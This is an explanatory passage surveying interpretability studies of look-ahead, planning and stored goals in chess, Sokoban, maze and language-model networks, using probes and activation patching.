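A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict something, such as the position of an object, from a network's activations. If it succeeds on new examples, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. For example, a probe might predict the colour of every parcel from the activations of a delivery robot that treats all parcels alike. A powerful probe may also compute something the network never does, such as the shortest route when the activations contain only a map. Researchers guard against this by keeping their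 probes simple, or by training the same probe on a network with random settings for comparison.

An internal intervention tests whether the network uses the information. If changing the activations for "red" to those for "blue" makes the robot deliver the parcel to another address, the robot uses colour to choose the address. In activation patching, a common method, the experimenter runs the network on two inputs that differ in one detail, copies some activations from the second run into the first, and lets the first run finish. If the output changes, the copied activations carried information that affected it. Patching can miss information that the network spreads over many components, so a negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one.

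### Future moves in a chess network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested whether a Leela Chess Zero network with 109 million parameters looks ahead internally. The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so an experimenter can change what it has calculated about one square. Because a player may not need to look ahead to solve an easy puzzle, the researchers selected from 900,000 puzzles the about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker version did not.

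In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The square h4 matters to the knight move only because the rook will move there later. Jenner and colleagues slightly altered each position, choosing changes that had a large effect on the strong network's preferred move but little effect on the weaker network. They then copied activations from the altered position into the original, one square at a time.

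In layer 10, copying the activations for the square of White's second move (h4 in the example) had an average effect large enough to reduce the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding the one that had been altered and the destination of the first move, the most influential would have reduced the probability only to about 37%.

They also found a component that often carries information from the square of the player's second move to the square of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting one number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same kind, was enough to reduce a 50% probability to 18% or less. A simple probe identified the square of the player's second move 92% of the time, compared with 15% when trained on a network with random settings.

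Together, these results are strong evidence that the network represents future moves and uses them to choose the present one. They don't show how often it does so in ordinary games, because Jenner and colleagues selected difficult positions that the network had solved. Changing the square of the opponent's reply had little effect, which is odd because looking ahead in chess normally means considering what the opponent will do. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply is usually obvious in these puzzles.

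*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that probes could recover some information about the opponent's replies even where patching showed no clear direct effect. It also reports traces of the player's third and fourth moves, although the fourth was close to the network's limit. In 609 positions with two roughly equal lines of play, changing the square of the second move in one line often made the network more likely to begin the other. The network therefore seems to weigh alternatives, a possibility that Jenner and colleagues had not tested.

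Cruz says he can't tell whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. The component that links later moves to the first move responds to similar patterns of captures and moves, whether they come immediately or a few moves later. A general procedure for looking ahead would work this way, but so would a learned pattern that the network can apply at several points in a sequence.

### Solutions that the network finds but doesn't play

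Look-ahead can affect a network's calculations without determining its move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* applies the part of the Leela network that chooses a move to the activations of earlier layers, which shows the move the network would have played if it had stopped there. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, an earlier layer gave the correct move but the network's final output was a different one.

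The look-ahead did not cause the errors. When the researchers repeated the tests by Jenner and colleagues on these puzzles, the square of the player's second move still had an unusually large effect. But the last layers shifted towards safer play. About 87% of these puzzles required a sacrifice, and in 68% of them the network chose a quiet move instead. When the researchers adjusted the activations in layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 72% of the puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same adjustment gained 519 solutions and lost 129.

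The network had probably learned a preference for safety that works in most games and was applying it where it doesn't. Training does not seem to have taught it to prefer safety to winning, because the search that supplied its training targets would have given the correct move an average of 93% of the weight in these positions. On the causal reading, intentionality is a matter of degree even within a single decision, because the represented future raised the probability of the winning move but other influences outweighed it.

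### Editing a plan

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a character pushes boxes onto marked squares. It can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting emergent planning in model-free reinforcement learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) studies a network that learned the game from reward, without built-in search. The researchers trained simple probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the character would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions show the route the network is about to follow.

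Bush and colleagues then changed the activations for particular squares to match those for a different direction. The character often followed the new route, even when it was longer than the original. This is better evidence of a plan than the probe results alone, because editing the representation changed a whole sequence of moves, as we would expect from its new content.

Taufeeque and colleagues (2025), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that a similar network contains an internal plan, which predicts its moves about 50 steps ahead. The network sometimes moved in circles at the start of a level, which gave it extra steps of calculation before it had to push a box. In later work, they traced how the network extends possible paths forwards and backwards, and how stronger paths suppress weaker ones. The network therefore does something like the direct optimisation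 that Millidge contrasts with a learned mapping, even though it was developed through ordinary training.

An experiment can change a system's route without changing its goal. When the Sokoban character took a different route, it still had to get the boxes onto the marked squares.

Anthropic found a language model planning over a much shorter distance. *On the biology of a large language model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which the model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, completed a rhyming couplet. The first line was about someone grabbing a carrot, and the second ended with "rabbit". Before the model wrote any of the second line, its activations already represented "rabbit" and another possible rhyme, "habit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that led naturally to "habit". When they inserted the idea of "green", it wrote a line ending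 with that word.

Here the edit changed the line's target ending and the model adjusted the words leading up to it, so it could still write a sensible line. But the target lasted for only one line, and it was a means of completing the couplet that the prompt had asked for.

### A language model's map

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studies GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, using behavioural tests, probes and internal interventions. The model receives a complete grid as text, with walls, its own position and a goal square, and chooses one step at a time after writing some reasoning. The grids range from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares.

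The model performed equally well when the researchers rotated or reflected a grid, so it was not just relying on familiar layouts. It could also fetch a key to open a door in its way. But it picked up the key in 17% of attempts when there was no door to open, and 75% of its wrong moves in those grids took it towards the key. The researchers suggest it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, a habit from training competes with the task at hand, as with the chess network's preference for safety.

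To find out what the model represented about a grid, the researchers trained a probe to predict whether each square was the model's position, the goal, a wall or open space. On 11-by-11 grids, it was right about 76% of the time, compared with 39% for a simpler, linear probe. The more accurate probe usually marked several squares around the true goal as the goal, and it missed many walls. Its best estimates of the model's and the goal's positions were still less than two squares off on average, even on the largest grids.

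The researchers then checked the model's mistakes against this blurred map and found that, on average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the decoded map. They conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds. Across the grid sizes, 87% of the model's moves were correct for the true grid and only 82.5% for the decoded map, so the map predicted the model's behaviour less well than the true grid did. The researchers reply that choosing a single goal position hides the model's uncertainty, and when they allowed several candidate positions, the decoded positions did account for more moves than the true grid. But allowing more possible goals makes more moves count as correct, whatever the model represents.

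The researchers used another probe to read the model's next ten moves at once. Before the model wrote its reasoning, the probe predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time and the first five moves in order 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would get all five right about 0.1% of the time, although a guesser who knew that moves often repeat the previous direction would do better. After the reasoning, the probe predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time, but the longer plan and the map were harder to recover than before. The researchers think the model's activations shift from representing the surroundings to selecting the next step.

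The researchers tested the causal role of these representations only on 7-by-7 grids. They moved either the model's position or the goal so that the best move changed, then patched activations from one version of the grid into the other. Patching one layer at a time never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts, but patching all the layers together did. In a control where the best move was the same in both grids, all 144 patches left the choice unchanged, so patching did not simply disrupt the model.

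The researchers conclude that the information is spread across layers. However, replacing every layer's activations for the text of a grid is nearly the same as showing the model the other grid, and replacing them all just before the answer is nearly the same as copying the other answer. So although the study shows that the model roughly represents its surroundings, the successful patches don't establish that the map or plan found by the probes caused its moves.

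### Can a classifier detect goals in general?

The experiments described so far looked for something specific, such as a move or the position of a goal. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to detect goal-directedness without knowing the goal. They compare two ways in which a system's policy could have arisen, for example by optimising for some randomly chosen reward or by picking actions at random. If both origins are equally likely beforehand, and a classifier puts the probability of the more goal-directed one at p, then:

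G = p ÷ (1 − p)

A probability of 80% gives a goal-directedness score of 4. The approach resembles Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices, except that a classifier learns the difference from examples.

In small simulated worlds with ten states, the most useful clue was whether the policy kept choosing to stay where it was, which optimised policies did less often. For language models, Xu and Rivera needed a substitute for reward. They reasoned that systems trained on sparse rewards, which arrive in only a few situations, have to look further ahead. They therefore trained versions of LLaMA-2-7B on maths problems, using either every token (a word or part of a word) in each text or one chosen at random. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the two kinds of model by their activations. Among models trained on a different set of maths problems, it scored those trained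 on one token per text highest, followed by those trained on ten and then those trained on all of them.

The classifier had learned something that carried over to new problems, but it may have nothing to do with goals. Learning from one random token doesn't give a model a distant outcome to aim for, but it also provides much less training per text, so the classifier might be detecting how much the training changed the model. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that they have no agreed standard for which systems are goal-directed, and they call their evidence preliminary.

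Rajcic and Søgaard object that two systems can have the same goal but represent it in very different ways, so a classifier trained to recognise goals in some systems may fail on others. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier did no better than chance at telling which task each network had learned. Rajcic and Søgaard's classifier read the networks' permanent settings, called weights, while Xu and Rivera's read activations, so this is not a close test of Xu and Rivera's method. Raw weights are hard to compare because networks can do the same calculation with their parts in a different order. But Xu and Rivera's classifier succeeded only on versions of a single model, so the objection still applies to any claim that it would work on other models.

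Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that a goal can lie partly outside the system. A mouse may find cheese by searching for something yellow, without representing cheese. This makes the mouse's goal harder to name, but the mouse could still have intentionality on the causal reading, because a representation of something yellow could guide its search.

### Moving the cheese inside the network

Evidence for look-ahead, a world model or a stored goal isn't necessarily evidence for the other two. A system looks ahead if its representation of a future step affects what it does now, as in the chess network. A world model must represent the results of actions the system doesn't take as well as those it does. A decoded map could be part of such a model, but the map alone doesn't represent what would happen after each move. A stored goal determines which of the possible results the system tries to bring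 about.

The chess network could look several moves ahead without storing the goal of winning. Training might have taught it to explore the kinds of sequence that winning players choose. To find a stored goal, a researcher would have to change the result the network plays for without reducing its skill, for example by making it play just as skilfully to lose. The chess experiments didn't include this test. Reducing the weight of the opponent's threats changed how the network tried to win, but it was still playing to win.

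The best-known attempt to redirect a network in this way involved a simulated mouse in a maze. Langosco and colleagues, who ran the CoinRun experiment, had trained the network to reach a piece of cheese that was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues found eleven sets of activations that tracked the cheese's position. They could often send the mouse to another part of the maze by raising an activation at the corresponding place, and the mouse still found its way through the passages.

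This comes much closer to showing a stored target than a probe would, because a small edit redirected a whole journey. In Flint's terms, the network was retargetable. But the control was partial, and the edits worked better for some destinations than for others. The network also represented the cheese's position in several places, so changing one left others that still represented the real position. The edits also did not remove the network's tendency to go to the corner, which still influenced its route.

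The mouse may have gone to the new place because the edit made its network represent the cheese as being there. In that case, the edit changed something more like a belief than a desire, just as moving the goal square in the language model's grid changed where the goal was, not whether the model was trying to reach it. Heyes and Dickinson tested belief and desire separately in rats to avoid this ambiguity. To test for desire in the maze network, researchers could look for an edit that made the mouse ignore the cheese and seek some other object wherever it was.

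Such an edit might not exist, even in a system that reliably reaches its goals. Rajcic and Søgaard cite research on mice whose brain cells track the animal's progress through a task, and argue that an animal can reach a goal this way without representing the goal itself. A network trained for a single purpose could work similarly, with its goal built into all its responses and no separate part for a researcher to edit. A language model has to accept a new target with each prompt, so it probably represents that target somewhere while it works. Any goal it kept from one task to the next would be harder to find, because the researcher could not change it by editing the prompt and would first have to guess what it was.
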